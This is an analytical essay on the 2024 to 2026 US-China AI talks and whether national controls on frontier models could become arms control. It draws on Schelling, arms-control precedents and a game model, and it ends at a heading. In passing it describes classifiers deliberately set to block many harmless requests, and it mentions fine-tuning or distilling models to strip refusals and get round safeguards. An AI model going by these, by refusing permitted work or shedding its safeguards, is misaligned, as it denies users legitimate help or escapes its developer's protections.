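# US and Chinese controls on frontier AI models as a basis for arms-control talks

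## Frontier models, their weights, and the US-China talks up to December 2026

American and Chinese companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In 2026 the two governments began official talks about the risks, and each also moved to control its own country's best models. In June the United States briefly barred foreign nationals from two American models. In July Chinese authorities were considering curbs on overseas access to China's most powerful models, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026).

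Arms control is cooperation between rivals to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Whether controls like these could grow into arms control depends partly on what the two governments have already agreed. On AI, they have agreed only to a few sentences from September about a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Most other information about the talks comes from interviews, speeches and one-sided summaries, and the American and Chinese versions often differ.

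### Models, weights and hosted access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the category as better ones appear, and the category has no agreed boundary. Before the first round of talks, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to settle some basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model". The passages on AI that the two sides published in September contain no such definition.

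A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. This can take months and many thousands of specialised chips, but the finished file is easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing requests that its developer taught it to refuse.

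Most users of frontier models have hosted access, meaning that they send requests over the internet to computers the developer owns or rents, and never hold the model's weights. The developer can record requests, block some of them, or cut off a customer or a whole country, and can reverse any of these decisions the next day. If the developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it loses this control over the copies and cannot recall them, as also happens when weights are stolen.

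Hosted access can also transfer some of a model's abilities, because a customer can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in July 2026 that Americans were finding "watermarks" of US language models on many Chinese ones.

Hosted access to a model and the security of its weights present different problems for a negotiator. Foreign customers notice at once when a government closes hosted access, and the government can reopen it as part of a bargain. It is much harder for an outsider to observe how well a weights file is secured inside a private data centre, and a leak cannot be reversed.

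### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Official talks on AI between the two countries began on 14 May 2024, when delegations met in Geneva under the Biden administration. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an analysis from May 2026. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency).

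Geopolitechs infers from the make-up of the two delegations that they had different purposes. Chinese officials seemed to treat AI talks as another way to steady the relationship, much as they had treated climate talks, while the Americans came to manage a specific security risk. The meeting produced no joint statement.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. Official dialogue on AI lapsed after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025.

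### Beijing, May 2026

The two countries promised to resume talks on AI during Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. On the second day, Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing "guardrails" for AI and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep hostile non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He added that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance". Lawder (2026) reported the interview for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

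Trump was vaguer, telling reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked which guardrails, he said he meant the standard kind "that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026).

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, gave China's brief account on 19 May. According to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua, Guo said the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments. He spoke of promoting the technology's development and improving its governance, and did not mention guardrails, a protocol or non-state actors. The only commitment in both countries' accounts is to hold talks. A Chinese academic assessment from Fudan University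 (2026) judged that sufficient, and credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue.

Bessent's protocol still matters because keeping a powerful model away from criminals and terrorists means guarding its weights as well as its user accounts. In May, the American side was therefore describing something close to a rule on custody of the weights. Later that month, Bessent still said the talks aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. By September, the two governments had stopped mentioning the subject in what they published about AI.

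### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In July, analysts told Reuters what Beijing wanted to discuss. Anthropic's Mythos, an American model whose hacking potential worried Chinese officials, was first on their list. They also expected Beijing to ask how Washington would control the release of future frontier models and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. One person familiar with the preparations said that China wanted a technical discussion, not a political exchange. A negotiation on access and custody would need to cover similar topics.

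The first meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, accompanied by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The Chinese summary, written by Xinhua and published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about economic matters. A single sentence at the end mentions that the two teams also discussed AI.

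American reporting included two points that are missing from the Chinese summary. Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's (2026) Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US side proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats.

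Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump lowered expectations, writing that "Super Intelligence (SI)", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reproduced the statement. At the White House that day, however, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

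The two governments nevertheless published matching commitments within a day of each other. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, a list of eight outcomes in which AI is seventh.

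| | US fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
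| Change of terminology | Both leaders agree to call the technology super intelligence | No mention |

The two versions match almost clause for clause in substance, which suggests that officials agreed on this part of the wording. The obvious difference is that the White House announced that both leaders had adopted Trump's term for AI, while the Chinese government continued to write "AI".

Both versions also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that there had been an earlier one. The New York meeting is the only candidate from 2026 that fits.

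Neither passage defines an incident, and neither mentions frontier models, weights, or who may use a model, although both governments had spent the summer on those questions at home. The commitment is to exchange views, and it requires no restraint from anyone.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote publicly that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan). His remark did not rule out a bilateral bargain, which is not global governance, but it also did not suggest that the administration was preparing the public for limits.

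Contacts between the two militaries proceed separately. The Chinese list adds, below its eight numbered items, that the militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but it does not connect the memorandum to AI. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that both governments had announced they would speed up work on the memorandum.

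### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue before the next summit, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Reuters reported his prepared remarks in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

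China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV's account of both speeches, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), Xie called for wider cooperation in trade, science and technology, and exchanges between the two peoples, while the specific plans for AI all came from Bessent. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human authority as areas of work either. Pre-release testing was therefore an American hope for the agenda that no Chinese official had publicly accepted.

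Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

The Chinese readout is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It attributes one sentence on AI to Xi, who said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the technology's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence", and that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The readout contains no pledge on military AI and does not mention testing or the incident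 channel.

The White House does not appear to have published a readout of its own. *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), which it released on the day of the meeting, is a notice about a television interview. The American account therefore comes from what officials told broadcasters, and it includes much more than the Chinese one.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Both governments had included the narrower 2024 statement on nuclear weapons in their summaries. So far, the evidence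 for the new agreement is Bessent's account, though Xi's remark about human control is consistent with it.

The phrase "minimum guardrails", which made headlines after Shenzhen, has even less support. It comes from an interview Trump gave NBC on the day of the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails" and then conceded that the two leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. No official text from either government confirms the phrase, so it is not yet an agreed term. Trump had spoken of "standard" guardrails in May and in September had wanted to leave matters as they were, so the word "minimum" is a poor guide to policy.

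### The November round of the dialogue

Both governments had promised an exchange under the new dialogue in November. Whether officials held one, apart from the leaders' meeting, is not established.

Some September reports suggested that the AI dialogue would have a separate session in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) referred to a "next round" that month, and the Associated Press described an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for the same month. The South Korean agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, took the American wording to mean the Trump-Xi meeting itself. Bessent's speech supports that reading, since he presented Shenzhen as the occasion that would advance the dialogue. As of 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes.

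The Chinese readout of 19 November does not mention a session of the dialogue, and Bessent did not describe one in the CNBC interview. The two sides most likely counted the conversation in Shenzhen, perhaps with some talks among officials around it, as the exchange they had promised, though an unannounced meeting of experts is possible. Neither government is known to have published an agenda, a list of participants or a result, so there is no public evidence that the dialogue has included technical work.

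Trump and Xi plan to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. Tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are already on the agenda.

### Who negotiates

Bessent has been the American lead throughout 2026. He announced the talks in Beijing, headed the delegation in New York, and described what happened in Shenzhen. The Treasury has taken over the role that the National Security Council and the State Department held in Geneva in 2024.

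It is less clear who leads the Chinese side. In July, officials in Beijing had not decided which ministries would take part. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in New York, but that was a trade delegation, and the Chinese texts of September and November name nobody as head of the AI Dialogue. The foreign ministry has made most of the public statements. Neither government has announced who will staff the incident channel.

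Putting AI into the economic talks has a practical advantage, because Bessent and He already meet regularly and have reached agreements before. It also exposes AI to disputes over tariffs and chips. Bessent denied that rivalry would affect the understanding on military AI, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he defended the new chip restrictions and called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

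As Treasury secretary, Bessent can commit the United States to more meetings, but he would need other departments to agree, or an instruction from Trump, to promise anything about chips or the military's use of AI. Chip restrictions belong to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, who had publicly disagreed with Bessent over how to handle them, and the US and Chinese militaries are negotiating their own memorandum.

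## Whether matching controls can lead to arms control

The September commitments require no restraint from either government. Each has also placed, or considered placing, controls on its own country's best models. Because such controls impose restrictions, they are a more promising basis for a bargain than the dialogue has been so far, though much depends on whom they restrict.

### What counts as arms control

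*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, gives the most widely used definition of arms control, as cooperation between rivals. The definition, which Michael Krepon quotes in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), starts from the observation that the military relationship between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Such cooperation counts as arms control whether or not the number of weapons falls.

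Krepon also quotes other writers of the period who defined arms control differently. Robert Bowie counted only agreements among several powers to regulate some part of their military capability. Donald Brennan wanted arms control to remove more danger than it introduces. Brennan's condition matters for AI because an inspector who checks how well a company guards its model weights may learn how to steal them.

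Frontier models don't fit the definition of arms control neatly. Schelling and Halperin, quoted in Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, were describing cooperation between enemies over "their military establishments", whereas a frontier model is mostly a commercial product. A rule about its customers is arms control only if it makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It could do so indirectly. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (2005) pointed out that both superpowers had an interest in not letting a third party drag them into war. The same kind of danger would arise if criminals used a stolen model to shut down a power grid and the victim blamed the rival government.

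Schelling did not think that such common interests depended on trust. He suspected that two governments would find it hard to reach a real understanding unless both could admit that they thoroughly distrusted each other. By that standard, the open suspicion between American and Chinese officials is no reason to expect arms-control talks to fail.

### Reciprocity with and without a treaty

Reciprocity is an exchange in which each side's restraint depends on the other's. In International Organization (1986), the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between particular partners, as when two countries swap prisoners. In diffuse reciprocity, the partners may be a group, and they rely largely on norms of obligation rather than an exact tally, as when police forces pass each other tips for years. Keohane thought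 that neither kind was a perfect formula for cooperation. Washington and Beijing have no history of favours in AI, so an early bargain would probably have to be specific, and they would have to agree on which concessions are equivalent.

The United States and China would not necessarily need a treaty. In Schelling's view, the main sanction behind any arms-control agreement is the expectation that "each will abstain only if the other does", and that expectation can exist without a document. His example was nuclear testing, which the Soviet Union stopped in March 1958 and the United States stopped that November, each on condition that the other kept to the pause. They had no signed agreement, and neither could inspect the other.

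*Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) calls such cases "reciprocal unilateral measures" and compares three ways of starting one. A government can take a series of conciliatory steps and invite its rival to follow, without waiting for a response to the first. It can take one step and continue only if the rival matches it, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat. Or it can specify the exchange in advance, for instance by offering to take 100 warheads off its missiles if the rival does the same. Specifying the exchange in advance worked best between the United States and the Soviet Union.

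Unexplained gestures were less effective. Between 1953 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut his armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and economic necessity. A government that closes its models to foreigners for its own security can expect a similar reaction, because its rival will see the move as self-interested and feel no need to reciprocate.

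The testing pause also shows that a dispute over another subject and a third country's programme can together end such an understanding. The United States and the Soviet Union had both refrained from testing for almost three years when the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, after a sharp dispute over Berlin. It justified this by citing the tests France had begun in 1960. The United States soon resumed testing too.

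### Denial, self-limitation and joint withholding

A government can use a control to deny a technology to its rival, to limit its own capability, or to join with its rival in keeping the technology from others. The same legal instrument may serve all three purposes, but the effects on the rivalry are very different. An export licence requirement, for example, can block a Chinese laboratory, a terrorist group or both.

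Denial is meant to weaken the rival, and the government that imposes it loses some sales. Under self-limitation, a government gives up something it could have built or used. Joint withholding leaves both rivals as strong as before, but each loses some customers and some influence abroad.

A control can look like restraint without reducing what a government can do. From 1966 to 1979, American presidents chose not to increase the number of long-range missiles the United States deployed. Bunn and Holloway leave this out of their list of reciprocal measures because the United States was meanwhile fitting its missiles with several warheads each, and the number of warheads that could hit the Soviet Union did not fall. Any control on AI models raises the same question of whether it prevents the government that imposed it from doing something it could do before.

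### The argument from matching controls

The case for building arms control on the two countries' model controls has five premises:

1. Both governments now control their best models.
2. The controls create legal categories and put particular agencies in charge of them.
3. The American and Chinese categories overlap.
4. Each government prefers mutual restraint to no restraint.
5. Each can see when the other breaks its side of a bargain.

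If all of these hold, the two governments have something to exchange, officials to carry out the exchange, and a reason to keep to it.

The evidence that both governments control their models is thin. The United States barred foreign users only briefly, and the July report on China described curbs that officials were still considering. But a bargain requires only that each government be able and willing to impose controls. The United States showed that it was both in June, when it cut off foreign users. China's willingness is less certain, though few people doubt its power over its own companies.

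One objection to relying on the legal categories is that each government wrote them for its own purposes and can rewrite them quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued its November 2026 chip rule as an "interim final rule", which let it skip prior notice and public comment. Schelling's account of informal restraint partly answers this objection, because a revocable limit can hold for as long as each side expects the other to match it. But he also thought that informal limits had to be simple and obvious, based on differences of kind and not of degree, like the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Export law rarely draws lines that simple, and the November rule is 132 pages long.

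It is harder to defend the claim that the two countries' controls overlap. American companies mostly sell hosted access to their best models, while several leading Chinese companies release their weights. A limit on open weights would mainly affect China, and a limit on hosted access would mainly affect the United States. President Jimmy Carter had a similar problem in the 1970s when he wanted to cancel the neutron bomb. The Soviet Union had no neutron bomb to cancel in return, so he asked for concessions in other areas and did not get them. China's government seems aware of the difficulty. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) reports that a state broadcaster's commentary account published China's conditions for the September talks, which included joint definitions. One reply is that categories do not have to be identical if both sides can recognise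 the same line. Schelling thought that even an arbitrary line could serve, but no such line exists yet for frontier models.

The premise that both governments prefer mutual restraint is probably false as a general claim about AI. Bessent wants to keep the American lead, and a government that expects to win a race has little reason to stop it. Khalid adds that the United States is already using the capabilities it would ask China to give up. He cites a June TechCrunch report that the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations. The premise is more plausible for particular subjects. Khalid describes a September agenda with three parts and argues that two of them, cyberattacks by AI systems and the sharing of threat information between laboratories, concern problems that both governments have. He calls the third, American complaints about distillation,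 a grievance. Jervis argues more generally that even rivals in deep conflict keep some room for cooperation, as both sides in the Second World War did when they refrained from using poison gas.

Breaches would be hard to detect because nobody outside a data centre can easily tell what its chips are training. The 1958 pause in nuclear testing suggests that imperfect monitoring may be enough for a while. But Schelling doubted that anyone would settle for good whether breaches could be detected. Between two rounds of the test-ban talks, scientists had found a way to muffle underground explosions, and he expected similar discoveries in every negotiation. New techniques might likewise let the US or China hide activity in 2027 that the other could have detected in 2026.

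The most serious objection holds even if all five premises are true. Each government is restraining its rival rather than itself. When Washington bars Chinese users from an American model, the United States still has the model, and China likewise still has its best models if Beijing keeps them at home. The two countries can keep racing under such policies, however symmetrical the policies look. The restrictions may even speed up both countries' work, because a country that cannot buy a technology has more reason to build it. Khalid thinks this has already happened with chips. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put its share of the Chinese market for AI accelerators at 95 percent before the American restrictions and zero after them.

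Governments that restrict each other's access can each agree to lift their restrictions if the other does. They can also use the same licences and agencies to restrict third parties. Governments have done both before and, more rarely, have agreed to limit themselves.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, the main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common guidelines for nuclear exports, which they published in 1978. China joined the group in 2004. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export law.

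This is the best precedent for turning national controls into cooperation between rivals. Moscow and Washington needed only to both oppose the emergence of new nuclear powers and to fear that a competitor would win any sale they refused. They did not have to agree about their own arsenals, which kept growing. As early as 1960, Schelling saw signs of a tacit understanding that neither superpower would give nuclear weapons to other countries, and he expected each side's restraint to weaken if the other was careless. *End of an Era* (Potter and Bidgood 2021) includes a chapter by Adam Stulberg and Jonathan Darsey on a similar tacit understanding between the United States and Russia about security and safeguards in the nuclear trade.

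The American proposal of May 2026 to keep powerful models from non-state actors has the same structure, but models are much harder to control than reactors. Few countries could supply a reactor in 1975, a reactor takes years to build, and the seller knows where it is. Model weights can cross a border in hours, and an open-weight release reaches every country at once. An AI suppliers' group would therefore have to restrict open-weight releases above some level of capability, which would burden Chinese companies more than American ones. The precedent makes joint withholding plausible for models that both countries already keep closed, but much less so for other models.

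### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy large numbers of nuclear weapons, and he challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Most were tactical weapons, short-range arms for use on or near a battlefield. The next morning, bomber crews at American air bases taxied their aircraft away from the alert parking areas, and by evening no American bomber was on alert for the first time in over 30 years, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2012). President Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October with Soviet cuts. Bush announced further measures in January 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin of newly independent Russia reaffirmed and somewhat expanded Gorbachev's promises, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. The American stockpile fell by half between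 1990 and 1994, according to a policy brief by Koch with the same title as the 2012 study.

In these initiatives, Washington and Moscow each limited their own nuclear weapons quickly and without a treaty, but the limits were less durable as a result. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, point out that the measures were not binding and did not provide for data exchanges or verification. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but the United States was not prepared to hold them, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

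The circumstances were also unusual. Both governments wanted to get rid of many of these weapons anyway. Moscow in particular needed the savings, and both worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. Jervis attributes the arms-control progress of those years less to clever proposals than to liberalisation inside the Soviet Union. In 2026, by contrast, no government has a surplus of frontier models it wants to scrap, and the political systems of the United States and China are not converging. The cuts of 1991 show that parallel, self-imposed limits can work without a treaty, but they give little reason to expect the same for AI.

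### Chips and rare earths, 2025 and 2026

The most recent precedent dates from the autumn of 2025, when the United States and China each widened their export controls. The United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists, and China extended its licensing of rare earths, metals used to make magnets, electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, each government suspended its new measure for a year as part of a wider tariff truce. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the truce and China's suspension were both due to expire on 10 November 2026. In September 2026 the two sides extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

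This was a pure case of specific reciprocity, and it worked because each side's control hurt the other badly and each could lift its own quickly. But the bargain removed controls, which makes it an awkward precedent for AI. If the two governments bargained over restrictions on their AI models in the same way, each would probably reopen its models to the other's citizens. That might improve relations, but it would not limit what either country builds or does with AI. It would also reward both governments for inventing new restrictions to trade away.

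A second episode shows how quickly an export control can lose its bargaining value. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Beijing told its companies to hold their orders and its customs officers to block the chips. Customs was still blocking them in September 2026. Washington had relaxed a control and received nothing from Beijing in return, because Beijing had come to value self-sufficiency more than the chips.

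The United States then kept chips out of the AI talks. Greer said the September talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc describes these controls as the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. According to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026), the purpose was to protect American technological advantages.

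Two months later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. The rule also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of diversion. Its stated aim was to hinder companies from "countries of concern" in using American chips "to train advanced SI models". Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia and that it took effect at once. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

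The meeting went ahead. So had the New York talks in September, even though Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, had described a new dispute over a blacklisted Chinese server maker as a threat to them. The two governments can evidently talk about AI while they disagree over chips, but so far neither has had to give anything up. An agreement that required concessions from China would be harder to reach, because Chinese officials could ask why they should limit their models while the United States tries to stop them from training any.

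Schelling argued in his essay that the more measures negotiators put in a package, the more the advantages to each side cancel out. If they split the package into small pieces, he warned, each piece may favour one side too much for the other to accept. Keeping chips out of the AI talks carries this risk, because although it protects those talks from the worst quarrel, it also removes the concession that China wants most.

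### How much detection a bargain needs

A simple repeated game shows how the chance of catching a cheat affects a bargain. In each round, both governments decide whether to hold back. Each receives a payoff of R = 3 if both hold back and P = 1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it receives S = 0 and the one that cheats receives T = 4. In a single round, a government does better by cheating whatever the other does, so it has reason to hold back only if cheating would lower its payoffs in later rounds.

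Let d be the weight a government puts on the next round. If d is 0.8, a payoff in the next round counts for four-fifths of the same payoff now. Let q be the chance that the other side detects a breach in the round it happens, and suppose that detection ends restraint permanently.

By cheating once, a government gains T − R immediately. If the other side catches it, it loses R − P in every later round, and the present value of that loss is d(R − P)/(1 − d). Cheating does not pay if this loss, multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least as large as the gain. Rearranged, the condition for restraint is:

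q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

| Gain from cheating alone (T) | Needed q if d = 0.8 | Needed q if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 |

With the original payoffs, a patient government keeps the bargain even if the other side would catch only one breach in eight. A less patient government keeps it only if there is at least a 50% chance that a breach would be detected. If d falls below one-third, a government breaks the bargain even when detection is certain.

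Rapid progress in AI tends to raise T and lower d, and both changes make a bargain harder to sustain. It raises T if a few months of secret work can produce a large lead. It lowers d if officials expect the next generation of models to make today's bargain irrelevant, or one country to pull so far ahead that later rounds hardly matter. Models already follow one another quickly. Anthropic restored worldwide access to its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026, by Khalid's account, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 fifteen days later. As the table shows, raising T from 4 to 5 while lowering d from 0.8 to 0.5 increases the required chance of detection from one in eight to certainty.

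Progress could also help if it makes unrestrained competition more dangerous, because P would fall and both sides would have more to lose. With P at 0.5 instead of 1, the less patient government needs a detection chance, q, of 0.4. Shorter rounds also help, because a cheat has less time to profit before the other side responds. If a government gives next year half the weight of this year, yearly checks need a 50 percent chance of detection. With quarterly checks, d is about 0.84 per quarter, and each check needs about a 9.5 percent chance, or roughly a third over the year.

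The numbers are only illustrations, and the game leaves out much, including false alarms, which would end a bargain that both sides were keeping. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of historical arms races, lists imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control among the sources of uncertainty between rivals. Problems of control would include a laboratory that broke the rules without its government's knowledge. Joanne Gowa, writing in the same issue of International Organization as Keohane, criticised the use of such games for understating what happens inside states. Above all, the game assumes that R is larger than P. Monitoring will not persuade a government to accept mutual restraint if it would rather race.

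### Five tests of negotiability

The two governments' interests vary so much by subject that a single verdict on AI arms control would mean little. Five tests can identify the subjects on which they might agree.

1. Shared loss: both governments would be worse off without the restraint than with it, and their own statements or actions suggest that they know this. In the game, R is larger than P for both.
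2. Little effect on relative position: the restraint would leave the distance between the two countries in AI roughly where it is, and secret cheating would not bring a decisive gain. This keeps T close to R.
3. Compliance that can be seen: each side could detect a breach soon enough to respond, without demanding access that would expose the other's secrets.
4. An authority able to commit: the officials in the talks, or somebody who can instruct them, have power over the agencies and companies that would have to change their conduct. This can fail in unexpected ways. When the Soviet Union stopped testing anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s, the Reagan administration refused to follow, and it was Congress that reciprocated, by cutting off the money for American tests.
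5. Separability from the chip dispute: the two governments could make the agreement, and keep it, while the United States went on tightening its chip controls.

The most important test is whether there is a shared loss. A subject that fails it has no prospects, because negotiators cannot create a common interest. They can sometimes fix failures on the other tests. Better monitoring makes compliance easier to see, a presidential order can supply missing authority, and a concession on another issue can offset an uneven effect on relative position, provided that the other side still wants what is being offered.

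## Controls on who may use a frontier model

In the summer of 2026, both governments seemed to be moving towards limits on foreign users of their countries' best models. By the autumn, Washington had lifted its ban, which lasted 18 days, and Beijing had drafted export rules that leave foreign use of hosted models largely unrestricted. A deal on access would therefore need a narrower basis than a shared wish to keep foreigners out.

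### A ladder of access

What a foreign state gains from a model depends on the kind of access it has. At the lowest level, public use, anyone with an account can send requests, and the developer's safeguards block the dangerous ones. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually still be far from anything dangerous. With public access, a foreign state gets the same help as any other user, such as with programming, and can also study the model's abilities and look for ways around the safeguards.

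Business customers connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) and can send millions of requests automatically. This scale is the main gain for a foreign state, because its companies can build products on the model or collect enough answers for distillation. However, those companies then depend on a supplier that another government can order to cut them off.

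At the next level of access, the developer relaxes the safeguards for vetted security teams, which need to do some of what attackers do, such as writing a program that exploits a flaw to prove the flaw is real. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic rates it above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. An intelligence service could use this kind of access to break into foreign systems or repair its own.

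Fine-tuning lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples while the developer keeps the weights. A foreign state could adapt the model to a specialised job, such as sorting intercepted messages, and might weaken its refusals in doing so. The developer can inspect the examples, but harmful training is not always obvious from individual examples.

If a government's experts can test a model weeks before its public release, they can learn what attacks it makes possible and repair the government's systems first, or exploit the flaws the model finds while nobody else knows of them. Anthropic has promised such early access to designated parts of the US government.

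### The American order of June 2026

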